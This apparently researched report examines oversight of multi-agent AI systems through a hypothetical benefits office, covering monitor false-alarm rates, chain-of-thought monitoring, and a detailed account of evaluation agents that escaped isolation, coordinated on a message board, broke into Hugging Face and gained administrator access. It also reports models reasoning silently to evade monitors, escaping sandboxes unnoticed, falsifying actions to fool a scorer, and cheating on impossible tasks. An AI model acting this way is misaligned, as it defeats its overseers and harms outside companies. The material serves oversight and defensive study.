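The company that supplies an office's model may have done little of this testing itself. Developers usually publish a new model with a system card, which describes the model's abilities and the results of safety tests. In late August 2026, Anderson found almost nothing about groups of agents in these cards, apart from some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5 and a simulated market called Vending Bench Arena. Anthropic lists "multi-agent orchestration" among the abilities it tested in Opus 5, but a model that is good at managing other agents could still be part of a group that does harm.

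Later cards suggest that this is changing slowly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, describes how the model behaves as an agent when it writes code or operates a computer, without the extra safeguards that customers get. Those tests are useful to a buyer, but they cover only one agent. The November card for Mythos 5.2 seems to go further. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a section-by-section review of that card, has an alignment section headed "The Anti-Swarm", which suggests that Anthropic now reports at least one result about group behaviour.

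The need for such tests is growing as developers sell agents that run continuously. In late September, OpenAI updated its GPT-6 Astra card with an appendix on "dots", which it describes as "always-on agents built to handle everything".

Even a thorough card couldn't cover the claims office's own instructions, registers and links, so the office would still have to test whether its review agent catches wrongful refusals. But it can ask suppliers for results that depend less on its own set-up, such as how often a model copies a cheat from a shared record or obeys another agent with no authority over it.

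## Watching systems in use and tracing failures to their cause

Once the claims office's five agents start deciding real claims, the office needs a monitor, which is a person, program or second AI model that checks a system's actions or written reasoning while it is in use. The agents produce far too much for an official to read all of it.

### The load on human reviewers

Five agents that take 20 steps each produce 100 steps a claim, or 80,000 steps a day. If a reviewer spends one minute on each step and works eight hours a day, the office needs 167 full-time reviewers.

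| What people check | Number a day | Minutes each | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every refusal, against the claimant's file | 200 | 20 | 9 |
| Every decision, against the claimant's file | 800 | 20 | 34 |
| Every step of a single agent | 16,000 | 1 | 34 |
| Every step of five agents | 80,000 | 1 | 167 |

A minute is barely enough to see what an agent did. If the agent reads 10,000 tokens (around 7,500 words) at each step, a person would need half an hour to read the text from one step. The office would need 5,000 reviewers to read everything the agents read, although much of that text repeats from one step to the next.

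Checking only the refusals takes nine people and covers the failure that worries the office most. But it misses other harms, such as a payment to the wrong account or a letter that reveals someone's address. It also doesn't show which of the 100 steps went wrong.

### False alarms

An automatic monitor that flags suspicious steps can reduce the reviewing load. Suppose one step in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of harmful steps and 1% of harmless ones. On an average day of 80,000 steps, it catches about 7 of the 8 harmful steps and raises about 800 false alarms. Only about 7 of the day's 807 alarms are for harmful steps.

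In general, if h is the share of steps that are harmful, s the share of those that the monitor catches and f its rate of false alarms, the share of alarms that are real is

hs / (hs + (1 − h)f).

In this example, 0.9% of flagged steps are harmful. Catching 99% of harmful steps would raise that share only to 1%, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 8%. When harm is rare, the number of steps reviewers must check depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate.

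The monitor is still worth having. Nine people could handle all 807 alarms at five minutes each, whereas reading every step would take 167 people. But the office can't hold every claim that sets off an alarm, because at 100 steps a claim, 63% of claims with no harmful steps would set off at least one. The monitor also misses 0.8 harmful steps a day, or 200 a year. If each one led to a wrongful refusal, that would be ten times the office's limit.

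The office can improve these figures by having the monitor check only the two steps in each claim that are hard to undo, sending the letter and making the payment. Suppose all eight harmful steps are of these two kinds. The monitor then checks 1,600 steps and raises about 23 alarms, of which 7 are real. But a letter based on a bad summary can look reasonable, so a monitor that checks only these final steps needs access to the original file.

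### Keeping reviewers alert

A reviewer who dismissed all 807 alarms without reading them would be right 99.1% of the time. Few people would do this deliberately, but a reviewer can easily drift towards it after weeks of false alarms.

Reviewers can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of checking it. The medical students in the experiment by Khanna and colleagues did worse when the AI's advice was wrong and came with an explanation. At the claims office, a reviewer might accept a refusal because an agent has justified it well, or assume that a claim is fine because the monitor raised no alarm.

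Random sampling guards against the second of these, because it includes claims that nobody has flagged. Re-examining 100 refusals a week takes nearly all of one person's time. If 20 of the office's 50,000 refusals a year are wrongful, which is its limit, the samples will include only about two of them a year. Sampling is much better at detecting a sudden change. If an update to the model makes 1% of refusals wrongful, the first week's sample has a 63% chance of including at least one, and the first four weeks' samples together have a 98% chance.

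That assumes the reviewer recognises a wrongful refusal. To test this, a supervisor can slip known wrongful refusals into the queue and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way, with machines that sometimes insert the image of a weapon into the scan of an ordinary bag. If the reviewer catches 45 of 60 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 63% and 84%, and they probably miss about one real error for every three they catch.

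Planted errors also give reviewers something to find. The office should tell reviewers that it plants errors, without saying which ones, and make sure no planted refusal reaches a claimant. The estimate is too optimistic if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones.

Software monitors need the same test. UK AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its evaluations and checked it against examples that people had identified by hand. The monitor may still miss some cases, so UK AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. Every model in the study tried to cheat, often without any mention of cheating in its written reasoning.

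### AI models as monitors

An AI monitor can read all 80,000 steps. At Claude Fable 5.2's input price, rereading everything the agents read and wrote would cost about $8.40 a claim, or $1.7 million a year, compared with $2 million for the agents. A smaller model would be cheaper but might not be able to follow the work it was checking.

The monitor can read an agent's actions, the reasoning the agent writes before it acts (its chain of thought), or both. Suppose an agent refuses a claim for lack of a payslip. The refusal looks routine from the actions alone, but if the agent has written that the payslip is probably in another folder and that a refusal will close the case sooner, a monitor that reads the reasoning has a good chance of catching the unjustified refusal. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the reasoning outperformed those that saw only actions, and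 that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why written reasoning is informative in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. A model may need to write down intermediate steps to solve a hard task, and it may tend to write them down on easier tasks even when it doesn't need to. Neither reason is guaranteed to last, because a more capable model may need fewer written steps, and training can change what a model tends to write.

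### Whether monitoring is keeping pace

In May 2026, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduced a report based partly on 25 expert interviews. Oversight methods still largely worked at the time, but the report listed more than twenty ways they could degrade. By December, the institute had measured some of this degradation in its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

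凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes one test of how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A monitor that relies on written reasoning would have nothing to read in these cases.

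In another test, researchers told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were instructed to omit the content, the test doesn't measure how often they do so in ordinary use.

The researchers also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This pre-release version had its safeguards turned off, but it still refused to try in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of its runs in the weakest one. The monitor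 caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

凤凰网科技 reports that UK AISI has seen no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Developers may also find it hard to reverse. The ability to reason without writing might come mostly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. If so, it is likely to grow with each stronger model, whatever developers do in the later stages.

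Changes in AI design could have a larger effect on monitoring. Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, warns that monitoring could rapidly become much harder if models do more of their reasoning internally or if agents exchange internal numbers instead of text. Staff in an office with five such agents could no longer read the messages between them. Redwood Research wants companies to publish externally verified information about how far their designs allow either practice.

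Some failures are hard to monitor because no single action is wrong. Suppose the document agent puts less effort into claims from self-employed people without saying so, and misses a relevant document in 16% of their files, compared with 10% of other people's. Ending a search early can look like an ordinary decision, and a monitor that checks one claim at a time can't compare that search with the one the agent would have done for someone else.

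The office could look for a gap like this by giving the agent pairs of files that differ only in the claimant's occupation and comparing how often it misses a document. If each file counts as a separate trial, the office would need about 490 files of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 10% and 16%.

AI monitors still catch a great deal, and no other method can yet replace reading models' written reasoning. But an office that approves a monitor after testing it should repeat the test whenever it changes the monitored model, even if the monitor stays the same.

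### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access, but they communicated through an internal store of software packages and used it to reach the internet. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI has published a detailed timeline.

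| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note for other agents in the software store | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | Around this time, a team saw an agent using the message board and getting internet access that it shouldn't have had |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the store | After an alert, responders found the message board; on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
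| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | After another alert, staff found the intrusion and took the store offline |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detected the attack and contained it |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems | After a third alert, staff stopped the tests and connected them with the attack on Hugging Face |

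According to its first disclosure (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards it applies to its released models because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI already monitored written reasoning in most of its internal coding agents and many training runs, but these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). That left ordinary security tools, which reported odd network traffic, an outage and unusual account activity.

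OpenAI had logged the agents' actions and their reasoning, which was often frank. One agent wrote that using a leaked login against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that analysing such logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring".

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans. However, OpenAI used hindsight from this incident to improve the monitors for its review of past runs, so their results in that review may be weak evidence of how well they would catch an unfamiliar kind of failure. Earlier alerts also hadn't been enough. Staff investigated the one on 27 June, correctly linked it to the test and the message board, and let the test continue. Other staff handled the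 outage a week later, and those leading the response didn't realise what the message board was or why it mattered. Rebuilding the store happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A rule like this spares a tired person on call from having to decide whether to pause, but it works only if false alarms are rare. The claims office's 807 alarms a day would arrive every 36 seconds, so it would have to reserve the rule for a few kinds of events, such as an agent trying to change its own permissions.

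Monitoring also needs to be fast. The agents had administrator access to several groups of machines within 13 hours of first running code on one Hugging Face machine, so checking the logs the next morning would have been too late. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how UK AISI added real-time monitoring of its tests after its own incident.

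Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a language model that sorts security signals from daily noise. The company then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused to process the attack data, so it switched to an openly available model on its own machines.

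When the disclosure came out on 16 July, Hugging Face knew in detail what the attackers had done but not whose agents they were. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies worked out that the agents were OpenAI's on 20 July, when OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face logins among its agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

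### What investigators could reconstruct

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the attack in unusual detail. Roughly 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files through the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The researchers identified the agent that started the board, the one that posted working Hugging Face logins, and the one that first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

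The researchers had records of slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest had disappeared when the agents' environments reset. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the researchers had to estimate when each one happened. At least 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained actions that agents had falsified while experimenting with ways to mislead the test's automatic scorer. The researchers found only small and obvious falsifications, but couldn't rule out subtler ones. They also never learned why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

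Nobody could read over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days, so the researchers gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 of computing credits. These agents were often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen logins to submit a malicious change with an innocent-looking description, and the reading agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

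About 5% of the attacking agents had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR couldn't rule out that the model was misleading in its analysis, although it found no specific case of lying. An office that uses the same model for its agents and its monitor has this problem on a smaller scale.

METR's account is independent, but OpenAI set the dates it covered, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and investigation was out of scope. For the June and July alerts, OpenAI is therefore the main source on its own conduct. According to The Decoder, METR has also asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth.

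### Why it is hard to find the cause

Attribution means establishing which agent, step and responsible person or organisation caused an outcome. It matters for repair as well as blame, because the office can't fix a fault without knowing where it is.

Often the records needed to trace a failure don't exist. OpenAI's agents shared a single login to the software store, so nobody could tell from the store's account names which agent had done what. The claims office can avoid this by giving each agent its own login and logging what the agent read, what it wrote, which tools it used, and which version of the model and instructions it ran. At a million tokens a claim, the log would grow by roughly 800 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. The agents must not be able to change the log, and the office has to restrict who can read it because it will be full of claimants' personal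 details.

Even with a complete log, the step that caused a failure can be hard to find. Hu and colleagues found that agents' misunderstandings often stay hidden until the final step. The step where a failure becomes visible is therefore usually not the one that caused it.

Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this job in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They call a step decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and treat the earliest such step as the cause. In the carer's case, the cause is the intake agent's summary, because a summary that mentioned her mother would have led to a grant. A review agent that read the original letter would also have prevented the failure, but the review comes later. The definition identifies where a failure began, which may not be the easiest place to prevent it.

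Researchers collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and people marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing. At these rates, the claims office would find the right agent for about 11 of its 20 wrongful refusals a year and the right step for about 3.

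Later methods have done better on the same logs. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) has a model suggest a hidden cause and predict whether correcting one step would have made the task succeed. It found the right step 47% of the time in systems put together by a program and 29% in more complex ones built by people. Today's models are considerably stronger than those in either study, so current figures are probably higher. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that people still need to check the answers.

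Some failures have no decisive step. When the document and eligibility agents send a payslip back and forth indefinitely, each has followed its rule at every step. The combination of the two rules causes the loop, and whoever approved them without comparing them is responsible.

A failure can also have so many causes that removing one would not prevent it. In most of the violations that Chidichimo analysed, correcting a single message would have changed nothing, because other messages supported the same decision. In the attack on Hugging Face, over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined in, and separate agents reproduced the same break-in techniques. Stopping any one agent would probably have made little difference.

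Investigators can learn more from the conditions around the agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR explains that some tasks were impossible by accident, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI found that training had rewarded similar cheating. The software store let isolated agents find each other, the monitors of written reasoning weren't running, and staff let the June test continue. Changing several of these conditions might have prevented the attack, so a search for the guilty agent would have missed most of what OpenAI could fix.

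Unlike OpenAI's investigators, the claims office can go back to a suspected step, correct it and rerun the rest of the claim, provided it saves a copy of the system's state at each step. Because the agents don't behave identically each time, it should run the claim perhaps 20 times with the correction and 20 times without. If the claimant gets the benefit in 18 of the corrected runs and 2 of the others, the office has good evidence that the step mattered. Testing five suspected steps takes 120 runs (20 for each correction and 20 uncorrected), which cost at most $1,200 at $10 a claim. Doing this for 20 wrongful refusals a year would cost at most $24,000.

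METR's researchers couldn't rerun the attack on Hugging Face in this way. It involved hundreds of agents and another company's live systems, and OpenAI had locked away the model that carried out most of it.

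## Choosing oversight to suit the system

The claims office can rerun a suspect claim only if it built the system to save copies as it runs. Many of the choices that make a system easy or hard to oversee come before any testing, such as which kind of system to use, how closely to connect its parts, and whose agents to let in.

### Can a simpler system do the job?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for simple models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Many organisations use a model that nobody can read and add a second model to explain its answers. Rudin objects that if the second model always matched the first, the organisation could use it alone, and if it doesn't, some of its explanations are wrong. If one in ten explanations were wrong, the claims office would give false reasons to about 5,000 of the 50,000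 people it refuses each year.

One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret, and it can use more than 130 facts about a person. Rudin compares it with three rules that a program learned from Florida records. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. They may also be unfair, but a judge can read them, see that they use sex and age, and object.

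Rudin expects readable models to exist for many problems, because very different models often fit the same data about equally well. The more such models there are, the more likely it is that a person can read at least one. But finding a readable one can take a lot of computing and expertise, and a supplier can charge more for a secret formula than for three rules that anyone can copy.

The usual reply is that simple models are less accurate. Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine shouldn't give up accuracy for interpretability. He thinks good evidence that a system is accurate matters more than being able to follow its reasoning. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. At the claims office, a drop of one percentage point in accuracy would mean 2,000 more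 wrong decisions a year.

For data in tables, the loss is often small. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. An additive model calculates its score as

b + f₁(income) + f₂(savings) + …,

with one curve for each input, and an official can look at a chart of every curve. If a higher score favours a grant and the income curve never rises, a lower income can never turn a grant into a refusal. For the office's 100 trees of depth 5, answering the same question takes a solver. But 100 trees that ask only one question each form an additive model, because a program can add up all the trees about income to make a single curve. The number of trees therefore matters less than whether each tree combines several inputs.

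Complex models are improving too. Hollmann and colleagues reported in Nature in 2025 that TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, beat well-tuned ensembles on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. An office can't rely on an average from other people's data, so it has to compare the accuracy of simple and complex models on its own claims. Rudin suggests that any organisation introducing a black-box model should have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The comparison takes little work next to the tests that a more complex model would need.

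Readable models are less promising for text. A fully readable model might give each word a weight and add up the weights, but it would probably miss the carer who writes "I've looked after Mum since her stroke". *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise, in which a language model scores a text on a list of named concepts and a weighted sum of the scores then classifies it. This was about as accurate as an ordinary language model and sometimes better. However, people can read only the final sum, not how the model arrived at the scores. The classification tests also used material such as reviews and news stories, which is much easier to classify than a benefits file.

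The debate about accuracy mostly concerns predictions, such as whether someone will reoffend, where nobody knows the right answer yet. Eligibility for a benefit is different because the law already contains the rule. If officials write the tree from the law and the ten fields are correct, no more complex model could be more accurate.

So the claims office needs a language model at most to read letters, not to decide claims. Suppose the model gets each of the ten fields wrong once in 1,000 times. About 1% of claims, or 2,000 a year, will contain a wrong field. Many of these errors won't change the decision. The office can also ask claimants to confirm the completed form before it decides. Some people won't notice a mistake, but checking an entry such as "carer: no" is much easier than finding the flaw in a finished refusal.

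### Can the office separate the parts?

Some jobs do need several parts that work together. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling will have serious accidents however well people run them. Interactive complexity means parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't quickly understand. Tight coupling means each step follows the last with little slack, so operators have no time to work out what is happening. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the system's structure, although they may be rare.

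The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 was Perrow's main example. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel indicated only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. They inferred from other readings that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Each fault was fairly ordinary, but the combination was very hard to understand in the minutes available.

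Safety devices add parts to a system, so they can also cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that designers had added late as a safety measure broke loose and blocked the coolant. Similarly, a review agent at the claims office could catch some wrongful refusals but send other claims back and forth without a decision.

Perrow classed welfare agencies as complex but loosely coupled. When a paper claim waits on several desks, each clerk has time to notice a problem. If the agency replaces the clerks with AI agents that pass on a claim within seconds, the process remains complex but loses the delays that gave people time to notice problems.

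Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, thought Perrow was too pessimistic. They studied organisations that run dangerous, complicated systems with very few accidents. On US aircraft carriers, even junior sailors can stop a landing if they see danger, experts take over from senior officers in an emergency, and commanders praise people who report their own mistakes. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two accounts in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. Sagan found many close calls behind a record that looked excellent from outside, and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better. In 1968, for example, a bomber circling a radar base in Greenland as a backup source of warning crashed nearby with nuclear weapons on board.

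The carriers' methods may also be hard to copy with AI agents. Carrier crews rehearse constantly and learn from near misses, but a supplier can replace an agent's model overnight, and much of what the office has learned about how the agent fails may then no longer apply.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), the engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues disagree with both sides. They argue that reliable parts don't guarantee a safe system. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs in 1999, the leg sensors probably produced a brief false signal, which engineers knew could happen. The software followed its requirements, treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines too early. Leveson's remedy is to identify dangerous states of the whole system and design controls that prevent them. Air traffic controllers do this when they keep aircraft far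 apart. Fewer planes can land, but one plane's delay is much less likely to endanger another.

Leveson's account fits the payslip loop well, because making either agent more reliable won't end it. The office can instead require the whole system to decide every claim or get it to an official within ten days.

Perrow's theory is hard to test because there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling. Offices can still use the theory to guide design, since they have much more control over both properties than a reactor's operators do. Heat builds up in a reactor whether or not anyone understands the readings, but an office doesn't have to send a refusal within minutes.

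### Designs that are easier to oversee

Replacing an agent with a fixed workflow reduces complexity the most. Reid and colleagues recommend considering this before building an autonomous agent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also notes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that fixed workflows suit some tasks better. The claims office could have a language model fill in the form, a decision tree apply the law, and ordinary software send the letter. The workflow will handle unusual claims badly, so it needs a way to pass them to a person.

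If the office keeps several agents, it can have them hand over work on structured forms instead of in free text. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which about a third of multi-agent failures came from poor coordination between agents. They also cite engineers at GitHub who blame such failures on "missing structure, not model capability". A form won't stop an agent from ticking the wrong box, so the final check still has to start from the claimant's letter.

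Narrow permissions limit the harm when an agent goes wrong. IMDA advises organisations to use several agents with narrow roles instead of a single all-powerful one. This conflicts somewhat with the goal of fewer interactions, because every extra agent adds handoffs. Separating roles is most worthwhile where one agent reads material from outsiders and another can do serious harm. An agent that reads claimants' letters might follow a malicious instruction hidden in one, so it shouldn't also control payments. The office gains much less by separating two agents that read the same files and can't change anything.

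Splitting the roles also fails if one agent can ask another to act for it. Reid and colleagues call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which an agent with permission treats a request from an agent without it as a legitimate instruction. They recommend checking authority again at every sensitive action and giving each agent only the permissions its task needs. At the claims office, the payment software would ignore an agent's statement that an official has approved a payment.

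Some limits on permissions are strong enough to replace a test. For example, the office would need millions of trials to show that its system almost never reveals a claimant's address to a violent former partner. Reid and colleagues describe a design in which agents handle only placeholders, and a trusted program checks permissions before it inserts the real data. The agents can't reveal an address because they never receive it. The office would also have to remove addresses from the letters and attachments that agents read, which is harder than hiding one field in a database.

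The office can apply the same idea to refusals by giving its agents permission to grant a claim or pass it to an official, but not to refuse one. Then no agent can issue a wrongful refusal, whatever its model does. About nine officials would have to decide the 200 likely refusals a day. They would still make mistakes, so they should read the claimant's letter before seeing any recommendation. The ten-day limit also becomes essential, because leaving a claim undecided is as bad for the claimant as refusing it.

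These limits have to be in the software. For human approvals, IMDA prefers system-level controls to instructions in the agent's prompt, which an agent may bypass or "forget".

Pauses loosen the coupling. Suppose the office holds refusal letters for a week and re-examines its weekly sample of 100 before sending any. If the sample reveals a faulty update, the office can stop the whole batch, but people with a correct refusal wait a week longer for it. Reid and colleagues also recommend a maximum workload for reviewers. When the queue exceeds it, the agents slow down or the office adds reviewers, so that they don't have to rush.

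Whether an action is reversible depends on whom the reversal affects. The office can undo a change in its database within seconds, but it can recover a mistaken payment only by demanding money that the claimant may have spent. As Robodebt showed, recovering money can do more harm than the original error.

IMDA gives a real example of sorting actions this way. Dayos, a software company, scored its internal IT requests by how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent isn't used for the last 10%, such as security changes. Dayos employees know when a password reset has failed and can complain immediately. A person whose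 claim is wrongly refused may believe the decision is correct, so the claims office can't rely on complaints as much.

Using a different company's model as the checker helps a little, although the two models will still make many of the same errors. Reid and colleagues also suggest having agents answer before they see each other's answers, which takes almost no extra effort and makes the other agents less likely to adopt the first one's mistake.

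### Who can see and stop what?

All these designs are meant for an office that controls every agent. Reid and colleagues divide multi-agent systems into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs all the agents. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their own agents and accept shared rules. In an open environment, agents interact with no central authority.

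| Tier | Example at the claims office | What the office can see | What the office can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Its own five agents | All their instructions, messages and logs | Any agent, at any time |
| Federated | The tax authority's agent answers questions about income | The messages between them, and any records the agreement provides | Its own agents, and the other agent only through the agreement |
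| Open | A claimant's agent files a claim and argues about the result | Only what the agent sends | Its own agents, and the connection |

When the office moves from singular to federated governance, it can no longer rewrite the tax agent's instructions, and it can test the two agents together only if the tax authority cooperates. An agreement can restore part of this control by specifying the format of messages, how agents identify themselves, who pays for mistakes and who settles disputes. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow a shared framework. The claims office would also want advance notice of any change to the tax agent's model.

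Parties to an agreement can still have different interests. A bank's agent might follow every agreed rule and still disclose as little as possible about its customers' accounts. Even two departments of one government can have different interests if they have separate managers and budgets.

In an open environment, the office also has no agreement to rely on. It may not know who runs an agent, whether 50 claims come from 50 people, or whether an agent it has blocked has returned under a new name. Problems can also come from the combined behaviour of many agents, as when AI-written claims flood a court. The office can protect itself by accepting claims only through a fixed form, limiting how many each account can submit, and treating everything that arrives as information, never as an instruction to its own agents. An official should still be available to people whose circumstances don't fit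 the form.

If the office approved its system under singular governance, that approval no longer fits once claimants start sending their own agents. A supplier's involvement changes less. Reid and colleagues still count a system as singular when a company hosts the model for the organisation, because the two jointly run one agent. But the office may have trouble investigating a failure if the supplier won't share its logs.

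How much of a decision an office can reconstruct also depends on the type of system. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) considers six kinds of record, including the information behind a decision, its logic and any human override. Systems of fixed rules provide five of the six by design. Learned models provide few, learned models combined with fixed rules provide more, and agents provide none in full. This is one researcher's analysis, not a test of working systems. The result for agents seems too pessimistic where one organisation keeps all the logs, since METR reconstructed much of the attack on Hugging Face. The result for combined systems is more useful to a designer, because it suggests that adding fixed rules to a model can make decisions easier to trace even though it gives the system more parts.

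### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans some uses, sets detailed duties for "high-risk" ones, and requires openness about some others, such as chatbots. Deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits is on the high-risk list, so the claims office would have much the same duties for a learned tree as for five agents. A tree that officials wrote by hand would probably fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI is not meant to cover rules defined only by people. Robodebt's averaging formula would probably have fallen outside it too.

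Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" (European Commission, *Article 14*). The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. Complexity isn't one of the three listed factors, but it affects how much work these duties take. One official can understand the limits of a shallow decision tree in a morning, but perhaps nobody can fully understand those of a system with five agents.

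These duties don't apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, explains that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding of high-risk systems and argues that the amendment delayed the duties without fixing this.

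US banking has a longer history of supervising models. From 2011, the main guidance was SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. In April 2026, regulators replaced it with guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance covers statistical models but excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. If the claims office were a bank, the guidance would cover its learned tree and its 100 trees but not a handwritten tree, the language model or the agents.

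The guidance isn't enforceable, and the regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises it for leaving bankers to work out for themselves how to handle agentic AI.

In November, the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners, announced in OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI in general, so the framework covers ordinary systems too. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank gives it, and the degree of human oversight, "rather than the technical sophistication". A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The law firm summary *OCC Issues Supervisory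 Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) notes that the framework sets no new requirements for banks. Complexity still plays a part, since the framework lists explainability and connections between systems among the factors a bank might consider.

State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own guide to inspecting AI. It gives examiners questions to ask, documents to request and tiers of risk, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

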